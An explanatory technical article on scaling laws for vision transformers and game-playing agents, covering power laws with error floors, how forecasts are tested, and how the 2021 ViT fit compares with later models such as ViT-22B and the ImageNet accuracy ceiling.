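# How well scaling laws predicted larger vision models and game-playing agents

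## What a scaling law forecasts and how a forecast is tested

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of data it trains on, or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers train a series of small models, fit the formula to their results, and use it to estimate how well a much larger model would perform before training it. Using the formula beyond the largest run in the fit is called extrapolation.

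Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, traces the idea of scaling laws to at least the 1980s. He credits Hestness and colleagues with bringing it to a modern audience in 2017, when they found that language models' performance followed a regular curve as the training set grew. Researchers have since fitted such curves for vision transformers (neural networks that classify images), for CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions, and for agents that learn to play board games and video games. Some of these researchers also made forecasts for models that were later trained.

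### The power law and the error floor

The simplest scaling law is a power law. With $E$ for error and $C$ for training compute,

$$E = aC^{-b}$$

where $a$ sets the height of the curve and the exponent $b$ sets how fast error falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log E = \log a - b\log C$, the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$. On log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law is therefore straight, and extending it takes only a ruler.

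In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) measured an exponent $b$ of 0.11 for their CLIP models on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. With that exponent, doubling compute multiplies error by $2^{-0.11}$, or about 0.93, so a model with 25% error would improve to 23.2%. Ten times the compute multiplies error by 0.78. Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times the compute, which is about 545 times for $b = 0.11$.

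The line cannot stay straight forever. Zhao and Ren treat the power law as the middle stretch of a longer curve. With very little data a model does no better than a best guess, and at the far end error levels off, or saturates. (The 2021 formula for vision transformers has a saturation term for each end.) The usual way to allow for the far end is to add a constant, the error floor:

$$E = E_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

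$E_\infty$ is the error that remains at unlimited scale, perhaps because some test images are mislabeled or because nobody could predict the next word of a text with certainty. When $E_\infty$ is greater than zero, only the excess $E - E_\infty$ follows a straight line on log-log axes.

Small runs may give no hint of where the floor is. Here are two invented curves, one with no floor and one with a floor of 10%:

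| Compute (smallest run = 1) | $40\,C^{-0.11}$ | $10 + 30\,C^{-0.16}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.7% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8% | 13.3% |

Up to 100, the curves never differ by more than about 0.3 points, so a little noise would hide the difference from a researcher whose runs stop there. The curves are more than two points apart at 10,000 and four and a half apart at a million. Their exponents also differ, at 0.11 and 0.16. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that a wrong floor distorts the exponent. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that several power-law terms look nearly alike over a narrow range of small runs, so slight noise in those runs causes large errors when the fit is extrapolated. This applies to a floor too,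 because a floor is a power-law term with exponent zero.

### Loss, error rate and Elo

The quantity a scaling law predicts matters as much as its formula. Training directly reduces loss. For a language model, loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it changes with every small change in $p$. Error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy, counts only wrong answers. If a classifier raises the right label's probability from 10% to 30% but another label still has 40%, its loss falls and its error rate stays the same. CLIP models are commonly measured by zero-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a classification task for which the model got no labelled training examples.

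Measuring performance by counting successes can badly distort a smooth trend. Zhao and Ren consider a task of $r$ steps that counts as a success only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, the score is $q^r$. With ten steps, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it to 60%. The distortion should be milder for naming the object in a photograph, which is not a ten-step task, but a smooth loss curve still does not guarantee a smooth accuracy curve.

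Games need another measure, because a result depends on the opponent. The Elo system gives each player a rating $R$ such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. Only the difference between ratings matters, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. Jones, who trained agents to play the board game Hex, set perfect play to zero. He also notes that the system's main weakness is its assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information.

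A scaling law in Elo is typically a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which is equivalent to a power law in the odds of winning. Under the Elo formula, player A's odds of beating player B are $10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$ to 1. If ratings rise by $s$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a player with $k$ times its opponent's compute has odds of $k^{s/400}$ to 1. Jones measured a slope of about 500 for Hex. Doubling compute then gives odds of $2^{1.25}$, or 2.4 to 1, and a win rate of 70%, which he rounds to two thirds. The line ends at perfect play, where more compute can't raise the rating further.

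### The compute frontier

One compute budget can pay for a small model that trains for a long time or a large one that trains briefly, and the results differ. A common formula for loss makes the trade-off explicit:

$$L = L_\infty + AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta}, \qquad C \propto ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training examples. If $N$ is fixed and training continues on more examples, the last term shrinks towards zero but $AN^{-\alpha}$ does not change, so the loss flattens at a level set by the model's size. The best split of a compute budget between parameters and examples balances the two terms. Zhao and Ren calculate that, with this split, the excess loss falls as compute to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, that power is $-0.15$.

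The compute frontier is the best performance reached at each level of compute, over all model sizes and run lengths. In the Hex experiments, each training run climbs from random play to a plateau, and Jones takes the maximum across runs at each level of compute. Cherti and colleagues group their models into bins by compute, keep the best one in each bin and fit a line through those on log-log axes. A line fitted to all runs would describe a mixture of good and bad choices. Because that mixture tends to change with scale, the line would have the wrong slope as well as the wrong height.

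In practice, the "best" loss at each model size is only the best among the configurations somebody tried. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher picks before training). With 4 configurations per model size they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So if a researcher tries the same small number of configurations at every size, the smallest models will probably end up furthest from their best achievable loss.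 The fitted line will then be too steep and overestimate the gains from larger models.

### Three ways to check a forecast

In a held-out test, researchers already have the results but leave some of them out of the fit. *Skaling* (2026), for example, proposes a new formula for language-model loss. Fitted only to runs that used little compute, the formula predicted 112 high-compute runs with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of an older formula. Such tests take little extra compute and can cover many runs. Their weakness is that the researchers can see the held-out results while they choose the formula and decide which runs to drop. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, report that they discarded the two shortest training lengths from every fit because doing so improved predictions on their validation models, which were larger than the ones in the fit. They kept a still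 larger size, 268 million parameters, for the final test.

A forward forecast is a prediction that researchers publish before anyone knows the larger model's result. Nobody can adjust the formula afterwards, and problems during the large run can make the forecast wrong. Cherti and colleagues, for example, saw sudden spikes in the loss when training their three largest model types, and only changing the number format fixed them. The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, made such a forecast for its Delphi series. According to the model card marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a pre-registered prediction came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest run and used 300 times less compute than that run. *Predict before you train* (2026), on models for particle physics, only partly meets this definition. Its five larger models were trained after the formula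 was fitted, and their losses were within 0.26% of the prediction on average, but the prediction and the results were published together.

The weakest check is a later comparison, which sets a newer model against an older curve that was not explicitly used to forecast its performance. The newer model usually differs in its data or training recipe, and those differences can change the curve. Cherti and colleagues found an exponent of 0.11 for their own CLIP models and 0.16 for OpenAI's, although the architectures were identical and the recipes largely matched. They suspect the training data caused the difference. A newer model that misses the older curve may therefore just follow a different one. Later comparisons are still useful for testing a supposed error floor. If a newer model gets well below the floor, the floor was not a limit of the task, though it may have been one for the original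 models.

Each forward forecast deserves more weight than any other single result, but it requires a large training run, and there are few such forecasts. One success could more easily be luck than 112 successes could.

### Measuring a miss against the forecast gain

Cherti and colleagues forecast that a CLIP model called ViT-g/14 would reach 79.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet if trained on 34 billion samples. When researchers trained it, it reached 78.4%, according to PromptLayer's catalogue entry *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*. The forecast missed by 0.7 percentage points, which is less than 1% of the predicted accuracy, so it looks excellent by that measure.

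The best model in the original study, though, had already reached 78.0%, so the forecast gain, meaning the improvement the scaling law predicted over that model, was 1.1 points. The miss is more than 60% of that gain. Guessing that the larger model would be no better than the existing one would have been off by 0.4 points, a smaller error than the scaling law's. Weather forecasters use a similar test when they compare a forecast with the rule that tomorrow will be like today.

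The same caution applies to percentage errors in loss. An error of 0.26% on a loss of 2.00 is about 0.005. That is good if the loss should fall by 0.05, since the error is only about a tenth of the gain, but if the loss should fall by only 0.005, the error is as large as the gain.

### Why uncertainty grows with distance

Lourie and colleagues show how an error in one small run travels into a forecast. Suppose there is no floor, so that fitting the law means drawing a straight line through $K$ points on log-log axes. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and the weight on run $j$ is

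$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}$$

where $u_j$ is the logarithm of that run's scale, $\bar u$ the average over all runs, and $u_*$ the scale of the forecast. With four evenly spaced runs and a forecast one step beyond the last, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error in the largest run passes into the forecast in full. An error in the smallest passes in at half size with its sign reversed, because a point that is too high at the left end tilts the line down at the right.

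Four steps out, the same formula gives weights of −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. If each run has an independent error of 2%, the forecast's typical error is about 2.5% at one step and 5% at four. The largest runs carry the most weight and are also the most expensive to repeat.

All of that assumes a known floor. When Lourie and colleagues also estimated the floor, using separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther out because the floor estimates varied widely. Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a conclusion about which model design is better. They compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that place its normalization layers differently. One version appeared to overtake the other beyond the tested sizes when each had its own floor, but not when they shared one.

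Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far forecasts can differ when their curves fit the same data about equally well. On synthetic runs, they found two curves within 1% of the best possible fitting score and extrapolated both to 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. The two estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of runs, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. Expressing the spread in compute also makes it look larger, since a small difference in error on a shallow curve corresponds to a large difference in compute. With $b = 0.11$, a 10% difference in error corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in compute. A wide spread also does not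 mean that the chosen curve is wrong, since Delphi's forecast held over an extrapolation that was also a factor of 300.

How far a scaling law can reliably extrapolate probably depends on the quantity it forecasts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of how often one language model solved benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and got worse otherwise.

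Published error bars often leave out part of a forecast's uncertainty. A common method, the bootstrap, refits the curve to many random resamplings of the same runs and reports how much the predictions vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this measures uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of new runs around it. Even an interval that includes both does not account for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape, which is one reason researchers have tried more flexible curves.

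## The 2021 fit for vision transformers and its two saturation terms

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues fitted one of these more flexible curves to a family of Google image classifiers. Their formula adds two constants to the two in a plain power law. One flattens the curve at very large compute budgets and the other at very small ones.

The classifiers are vision transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of items, originally the words of a text, and each layer updates every item using information from the others. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted this design to pictures in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by cutting each picture into square patches and treating the patches as the sequence. With patches 14 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 256 patches.

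A model's name gives its size and its patch width, so L/16 is a "large" model with 16-pixel patches and Ti/16 is a "tiny" one. Smaller patches make the sequence longer, which increases the computation needed to run the model. B/16 and B/32 have almost the same number of parameters, but B/16 needs four times as many operations per image. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) compared curves for different patch sizes and found that the best size changes with the compute budget. A compute frontier for vision transformers therefore has to include models with several patch sizes as well as several parameter counts.

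### Earlier extrapolations of ImageNet error

Hestness, Narang and colleagues had already measured how error falls as the training set grows, for images, translation, language modelling and speech (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They found power laws in all four. The image curves also had a flat stretch at the start, where there was too little data to learn a good classifier (blog summary with the same title, 2018). The study did not provide a way to predict the error of a particular large model from small ones.

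Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) did attempt such predictions in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They trained ResNet-50 at seven widths and on seven fractions of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. ResNet-50 is an older type of image classifier that slides small filters across the picture. Their formula has a power-law term for the amount of data, another for model size, and a constant for the error floor. They applied an extra function to these terms so that the predicted error levels off at that of random guessing for the smallest runs.

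To test the formula on held-out runs, they fitted it to the 20 combinations with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the images. They then predicted the error rates of the six combinations that exceeded both limits, the largest of which takes about 128 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions missed by an average of 4.5% of the measured error rate, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For an error rate of 25%, the average miss would be about 1.1 percentage points.

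The same procedure's predictions of language-model loss were off by only 0.5% on average. Loss may therefore be easier to predict than error rate, but a 1% change in one doesn't necessarily reflect the same amount of learning as a 1% change in the other. Rosenfeld and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed at every scale, so they extrapolated the performance of a single training recipe, not the best performance achievable at each compute budget.

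### The models and the two measurements

Zhai and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with models of 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters and datasets of 1 million to 3 billion images. The datasets of up to 13 million images come from ImageNet-21k, a public collection, and those of 30 million or more from JFT-3B, a private Google collection whose labels are noisy because they are partly automatic.

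"Scaling Vision Transformers" measured compute in TPUv3 core-days, where one core-day is a day's work by one core of a Google TPUv3 chip. Its runs took from less than one core-day to more than 10,000. Chip time depends on both the hardware and how efficiently the software uses it, so anyone with different equipment would need to convert their compute budget to TPUv3 core-days before using the formula.

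To save compute, Zhai and colleagues got results for several training lengths from a single run. They kept the learning rate fairly high for most of the run, and whenever they wanted a finished model they lowered the rate towards zero from that point. They list 262 combinations of model, dataset size and training length for the JFT images, but results from the same run are not independent, because they share the same chance effects. Only seven of the 262 come from the two largest models, and those seven probably do most to determine the floor.

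The models learned to predict JFT's labels, but the scaling law describes their error on ImageNet, which the researchers measured in two ways. In fine-tuning, they continued to train the whole model on ImageNet's training images. In the 10-shot test, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its features (a linear probe), using ten labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning gives much lower error. The best L/16 model's error was 11.5% after fine-tuning and 18.5% in the 10-shot test.

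### Building the formula term by term

Zhai and colleagues found that the power law $E = aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is error and $C$ is compute, described the compute frontier over more than two orders of magnitude of compute but failed at the lowest and highest amounts.

At the top, error did not appear to be heading for zero, so they added an error floor, $c$.

At the bottom, the smallest models did better than the power law predicted. This has to happen eventually, since $aC^{-b}$ grows without limit as compute approaches zero, whereas no classifier can have an error above 100%. Even a classifier that always names the most common class gets some answers right at almost no cost. A constant $d$, added to the compute, takes care of this end:

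$$E = a(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

The error stays close to $ad^{-b} + c$ when $C$ is much smaller than $d$, and the shift makes almost no difference when $C$ is much larger. Including $d$ still helps with forecasting, because without it the unexpectedly good results of the smallest models would make the fitted slope too shallow.

With $E$ as a fraction and $C$ in core-days, Zhai and colleagues give these fits for the models trained on JFT:

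$$E_{\text{fine-tuned}} = 0.26\,(C + 0.01)^{-0.35} + 0.09$$

$$E_{\text{10-shot}} = 0.63\,(C + 0.52)^{-0.32} + 0.12$$

The shift $d$ matters only in the 10-shot fit. That formula gives an error of about 90% at zero compute, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 99.9%, so $d$ is better understood as describing how the curve bends near the smallest runs than as measuring an untrained model. The fine-tuning formula gives an impossible error of 139% at zero compute. At one core-day, its shift changes the error by only 0.1 points, so only one of its two saturation terms has a noticeable effect over the range of the experiments.

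Later researchers have kept both corrections. The fits in *Navigating Scaling Laws* have the same four constants, and *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) also allows for saturation at low compute.

### The formula at 100 and 10,000 core-days

At 100 core-days, $100^{-0.35}$ is about 0.20. Multiplying by 0.26 gives 0.052, and adding the floor of 0.09 gives a fine-tuned error of 14.2%. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

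| | 100 core-days | 10,000 core-days | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned error | 14.2% | 10.0% | 9% |
| 10-shot error | 26.4% | 15.3% | 12% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute in the table removes 4.2 points of fine-tuned error. After that, more compute can remove at most about one more point. If there were no floor and the whole 14.2% shrank with an exponent of 0.35, the error at 10,000 core-days would be 2.8%.

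Because of the floor, $b$ is also not the slope that a reader would see on a log-log plot. The slope at any point has the size

$$b \cdot \frac{C}{C+d} \cdot \frac{E-c}{E}$$

The slope of the 10-shot curve stays between about 0.17 and 0.22 from 1 to 100 core-days because the two saturation terms bend the curve in opposite directions and roughly cancel, so that stretch would look nearly straight. The fine-tuned curve has no comparable stretch, and its slope falls from 0.26 to 0.13 over the same range.

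Someone who had only small runs could easily predict too low an error by extending the straight part of the curve. A straight line through the 10-shot curve at 1 and 100 core-days reaches an error of 10.4% at 10,000 core-days, where the fitted curve gives 15.3%. The best model in the study reached 15.1%.

### Models held back by their size or their data

The formula describes the compute frontier, and a model's error can be well above it. Zhai and colleagues give two clear cases, L/16 trained on too few images and Ti/16 trained on any number. The table below shows the lowest error each model reached on each dataset, across all training lengths.

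| Training images | L/16, 10-shot | L/16, fine-tuned | Ti/16, 10-shot | Ti/16, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 27.8% | 14.4% | 48.4% | 22.5% |
| 300 million | 20.5% | 12.0% | 48.1% | 22.2% |
| 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.0% | 47.8% | 22.3% |
| 3 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 47.9% | 22.4% |

With 30 million training images, L/16's 10-shot error stopped falling at between 27% and 28%, while on the two largest datasets it reached 19% or slightly less. Ti/16 was limited by its size. It has 5.5 million parameters, compared with 303 million for L/16, and a hundred times more images lowered its error by about half a point at most.

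Longer training on the small dataset eventually made L/16 worse. Its 10-shot error was lowest after 400,000 steps, when it had trained on each image about 55 times. By 4 million steps, the error had risen to 32.8%. Fine-tuned error hardly changed between those two points, perhaps because fine-tuning can repair some of the damage. The formula cannot represent the rise in 10-shot error, because the error it predicts only falls as compute grows.

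Larger models also learned more from each image. Ti/16 had to see nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to match it in the 10-shot test, and about 20 times as many to match it after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues conclude that model size must grow with the compute budget to stay on the frontier.

Any forecast from the curve therefore assumes that the future model will have a suitable size and enough data. The study's largest models may already have had too little data. They were still improving when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images, and there was no larger dataset to try. Some of the apparent floor could therefore come from a shortage of data.

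### The check on ImageNet-21k

Zhai and colleagues repeated the exercise with models trained on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k. The 10-shot fit was

$$E = 0.96\,(C + 1.57)^{-0.61} + 0.24$$

The same type of curve fitted again, which "Scaling Vision Transformers" takes as a sign that its conclusions generalize well. That seems fair for the shape of the curve, but the constants changed a great deal. The exponent went from 0.32 to 0.61, and the floor doubled from 12% to 24%.

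Both fits measure error on the same ImageNet task, and L/16 trained on JFT had an error of 18.5%. So 24%, if it is a real limit, is a limit for models trained on this smaller dataset, not a limit of the task. To make a forecast for a new dataset, a researcher would have to train a new series of small models on it.

The curve fitted some other image tests less well. For few-shot classification of cat and dog breeds, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is imperfect and suggest that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal". On a test of classifying bird species, their largest model scored 88.8% with ten examples per class, one point below the next largest.

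### ViT-G/14 and the absence of a forecast

The largest model, ViT-G/14, has 1.84 billion parameters. It reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time, and 84.86% in the 10-shot test. On a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, it beat an older model, ViT-H/14, by only 0.09 points, which Zhai and colleagues saw as a sign that the task was close to saturation.

The researchers did not predict this result from smaller models, so it is not good evidence for the scaling law. ViT-G/14 appears in the plot to which they fitted the curve, and they report neither a prediction made before its training nor a fit that left it out.

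*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates from that plot that ViT-G/14 used more than 30,000 core-days of compute. At 30,000 core-days, the fine-tuning formula gives an error of 9.7%, close to the measured 9.55%.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The published floor of 0.09 is rounded and could stand for anything from 8.5% to 9.5%. ViT-G/14 also had advantages in fine-tuning that most of the smaller models lacked. It used images 518 pixels wide, while models smaller than g/14 used 384, and it was the only model whose weights the researchers averaged over the course of fine-tuning. In the 10-shot test, which involved neither advantage, the formula gives an error of 14.3% and ViT-G/14 had 15.1%, a gap slightly larger than rounding can explain.

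Even leaving ViT-G/14 out of the fit would have provided only a weak held-out test. Based on operation counts per image, the longest run of the next largest model, g/14, had already used about 70% as much compute. The 10-shot formula predicts an improvement of only about 0.3 points from that increase in compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested much smaller networks, but their test covered a factor of 128.

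Zhai and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold beyond the scale they studied or for other families of models. Dai and colleagues soon introduced one such family, CoAtNet, which combines a transformer with the sliding filters of older networks. Trained on the same JFT-3B images, CoAtNet-6 matched ViT-G/14's 90.45% accuracy with 6,600 core-days. CoAtNet-7 reached 90.88% with 20,100, an error of 9.1% at a budget where the vision-transformer formula gives 9.8%. A better design can therefore lower error by more than a large increase in compute would, though this doesn't refute the formula, which was never meant for such models.

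The warning about scale was harder to check. For a vision transformer with ten times ViT-G/14's compute, the formulas predict a gain of about 0.4 points after fine-tuning and 1.2 points in the 10-shot test. A 0.4-point gain is hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in the training recipe. Google's later vision transformers, ViT-e and ViT-22B, could clearly contradict the fine-tuning curve only if their error rates fell below its 9% floor.

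## Larger vision transformers and the ImageNet ceiling

Google later trained two vision transformers larger than ViT-G/14. ViT-e has 3.9 billion parameters, about twice as many as ViT-G/14, and ViT-22B has 21.7 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) compares ViT-22B with the earlier models. Zhai and colleagues made no forecast for ViT-e or ViT-22B, so any comparison with their 2021 curve was made after the fact.

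### Shrinking gains from added parameters

The most consistent results come from linear probes, which Djolonga and colleagues trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images rather than just ten per class. They also tested the classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

The exponents in the table below are local. Each is the slope of the line, on log-log axes, between a model and the one above it:

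$$b = \frac{\log(E_1/E_2)}{\log(N_2/N_1)}$$

where $E$ is the error rate and $N$ the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Local exponent | ObjectNet accuracy | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 86 million | 84.20% | | 56.01% | |
| L/16 | 303 million | 86.66% | 0.13 | 63.84% | 0.16 |
| g/14 | 1.01 billion | 88.51% | 0.12 | 68.84% | 0.12 |
| G/14 | 1.84 billion | 88.98% | 0.07 | 69.55% | 0.04 |
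| e/14 (ViT-e) | 3.93 billion | 89.26% | 0.03 | 71.54% | 0.09 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.51% | 0.014 | 74.30% | 0.06 |

On ImageNet, the exponent falls with each increase in model size. Halving the error takes about 200 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.13 and more than $10^{21}$ times as many at 0.014. ViT-22B has 5.5 times the parameters of ViT-e and scores 0.25 percentage points higher, a difference of 125 of the 50,000 test images. This gain is probably not just noise from training the probes, since Djolonga and colleagues repeated some of these experiments and got almost identical results.

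A straight line through B/16 and g/14 on log-log axes would have overestimated the gain from scaling to 21.7 billion parameters. It gives an error of 7.7%, which is 3.8 points lower than g/14's, but the actual improvement was 1.0 point.

Adding an error floor to the power law doesn't make the forecast accurate. The curve that passes exactly through the first three models has a floor of about 4.5% and predicts an error of 8.3% for ViT-22B, which is still more than two points too low. The curve through the last three models has a floor of about 10.4%, but that can't be a limit of the task, because fine-tuned versions of these models have errors between 9% and 10% on the same images.

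Accuracy on ObjectNet kept improving, though unevenly. The last step added 2.8 points, with an exponent about four times the one for ImageNet. But progress slowed. A straight line through B/16 and g/14 predicts an ObjectNet error of 20.3% for ViT-22B, while the measured error was 25.7%. ViT-22B achieved half of the predicted gain, compared with about a quarter on ImageNet.

These exponents come from a series of published models that differ in more than size. B/16 and L/16 have larger patches than the other four. ViT-22B also has a slightly different architecture, because the standard recipe became unstable at around 8 billion parameters. The training data grew from about 3 billion images to about 4 billion, but ViT-22B saw only about 11.5 billion samples during training, compared with about 20 billion for ViT-G/14. Shorter training could therefore explain some of the slowdown in the last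 row.

### ViT-22B against the 2021 formula

The 2021 formula predicts error from training compute in TPUv3 core-days, but Google trained ViT-22B on the newer TPUv4. The run had 177,000 steps of roughly 65,000 images, each split into 256 patches, for a total of about 2.9 trillion patches. At the reported speed of 1,150 patches per second per core, the run took about 30,000 TPUv4 core-days.

A TPUv4 core is much faster than a TPUv3 core, so converting between their core-days requires operation counts. Processing an image takes roughly two operations per parameter per patch, or about 11 trillion for ViT-22B and 0.53 trillion for ViT-g/14. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) report in *Getting ViT in Shape* that training ViT-g/14 on 16 billion samples took 210,000 TPUv3 core-hours, or 8,750 core-days. ViT-22B's run used about 15 times as many operations, equivalent to about 130,000 TPUv3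 core-days. Scaling up from the estimate of 30,000 core-days for ViT-G/14 instead gives nearly 200,000.

Fortunately, the uncertainty hardly matters this close to the floor:

| | 30,000 core-days (ViT-G/14) | 130,000 core-days | 200,000 core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fine-tuned error | 9.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Predicted 10-shot error | 14.3% | 13.5% | 13.3% |

After fine-tuning, ViT-22B's error was 9.38%, almost exactly as predicted. Djolonga and colleagues put ViT-G/14's error at 9.67% in the same set of tests, so ViT-22B improved on it by 0.3 points, as the formula predicts.

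Still, this is weak support for the formula. Its published floor is rounded, so agreement to a few hundredths of a point must be partly luck. A guess that ViT-22B would do no better than ViT-G/14 would have missed by only 0.3 points. ViT-e has less than a fifth of ViT-22B's parameters but did slightly better, with an accuracy of 90.7% to 90.9% depending on how the test images were prepared. Neither model's error rate fell below the 9% floor.

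The 10-shot formula predicts a gain of about one point over ViT-G/14, which should be easier to detect. But Djolonga and colleagues give their few-shot results only as plots, and a one-point gain is too small to read from them. They report that larger models did no better on some of their 25 few-shot tasks. One possible reason is that ViT-22B represents each image with 6,144 numbers, compared with 1,664 for ViT-G/14, so a classifier trained on a handful of images can overfit more easily.

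### Wrong and ambiguous labels

One explanation for the ceiling is that some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it is labeled "lamp", a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues published corrected labels for the test images, called ReaL, which allow more than one right answer per image. Zhai and colleagues cite that work when they say their floor supports "the notion of fundamental performance ceilings for ImageNet".

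If errors in the original labels were the whole explanation, accuracy on ReaL should keep rising towards 100%. It flattens even earlier than accuracy on the original labels. These are the linear probes again:

| Model | Original labels | ReaL labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 84.20% | 88.79% | 4.6 points |
| L/16 | 86.66% | 90.05% | 3.4 points |
| g/14 | 88.51% | 90.50% | 2.0 points |
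| G/14 | 88.98% | 90.60% | 1.6 points |
| e/14 | 89.26% | 90.74% | 1.5 points |
| ViT-22B | 89.51% | 90.94% | 1.4 points |

From L/16 to ViT-22B, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the original labels but by only 0.9 on ReaL. About two thirds of the apparent progress therefore disappears with ReaL's better labels. The larger models may have become better at guessing which of several acceptable labels ImageNet's annotators had picked, a statistical skill distinct from recognizing objects.

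Very different models also end up in nearly the same place on ReaL. The scores below are for fully fine-tuned models:

| Model | Type | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | convolutional network | 90.54% |
| ViT-H/14 | vision transformer | 90.72% |
| ViT-G/14 | vision transformer | 90.81% |
| FixNoisy-L2 | convolutional network | 90.9% |
| MAE→WSP | vision transformer, trained on Instagram images | 90.9% |
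| Meta Pseudo Labels | convolutional network | 91.02% |
| ViT-e | vision transformer | 91.1% |

(Convolutional networks are the older, filter-based classifiers such as ResNet-50.) If the models caused the limit, those with different designs and training data would probably stop at different levels, but these seven score within 0.6 points of each other. The most likely reason is a limit in the test itself, such as images that remain ambiguous or mislabeled in ReaL. The same images may also be hard for all seven models. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to look at the images that every model gets wrong.

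### Tests with more room to improve

If the ceiling belongs to ImageNet, larger models should continue to improve on other tests. ObjectNet gives the clearest contrast. After fine-tuning at the same image resolution, ViT-22B was 0.1 points worse than ViT-e on ImageNet and 4.2 points better on ObjectNet. The same happened with zero-shot accuracy, which Djolonga and colleagues measured after training a text model to match each vision model's frozen features:

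| Vision model | ImageNet | ImageNet with ReaL labels | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/14 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 82.5% |
| e/14 | 85.4% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| ViT-22B | 85.9% | 88.6% | 87.6% |

ViT-22B made no progress over g/14 on ReaL, but it removed more than a quarter of the error on ObjectNet.

Results on the other ImageNet variants were mixed. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because earlier models misclassified them, linear-probe accuracy rose by 2.2 points from ViT-e to ViT-22B. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy was already above 94% and fell by 0.1 points.

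The gain from ViT-e to ViT-22B was large for depth estimation, which is a different skill from naming objects. Djolonga and colleagues trained a linear layer to estimate depth in street scenes from each model's frozen features. Average relative error fell from 0.204 with ViT-e to 0.166 with ViT-22B. The local exponent is 0.12, as steep as on ImageNet between L/16 and g/14. Both models had the same training data, so a larger dataset does not explain the gain.

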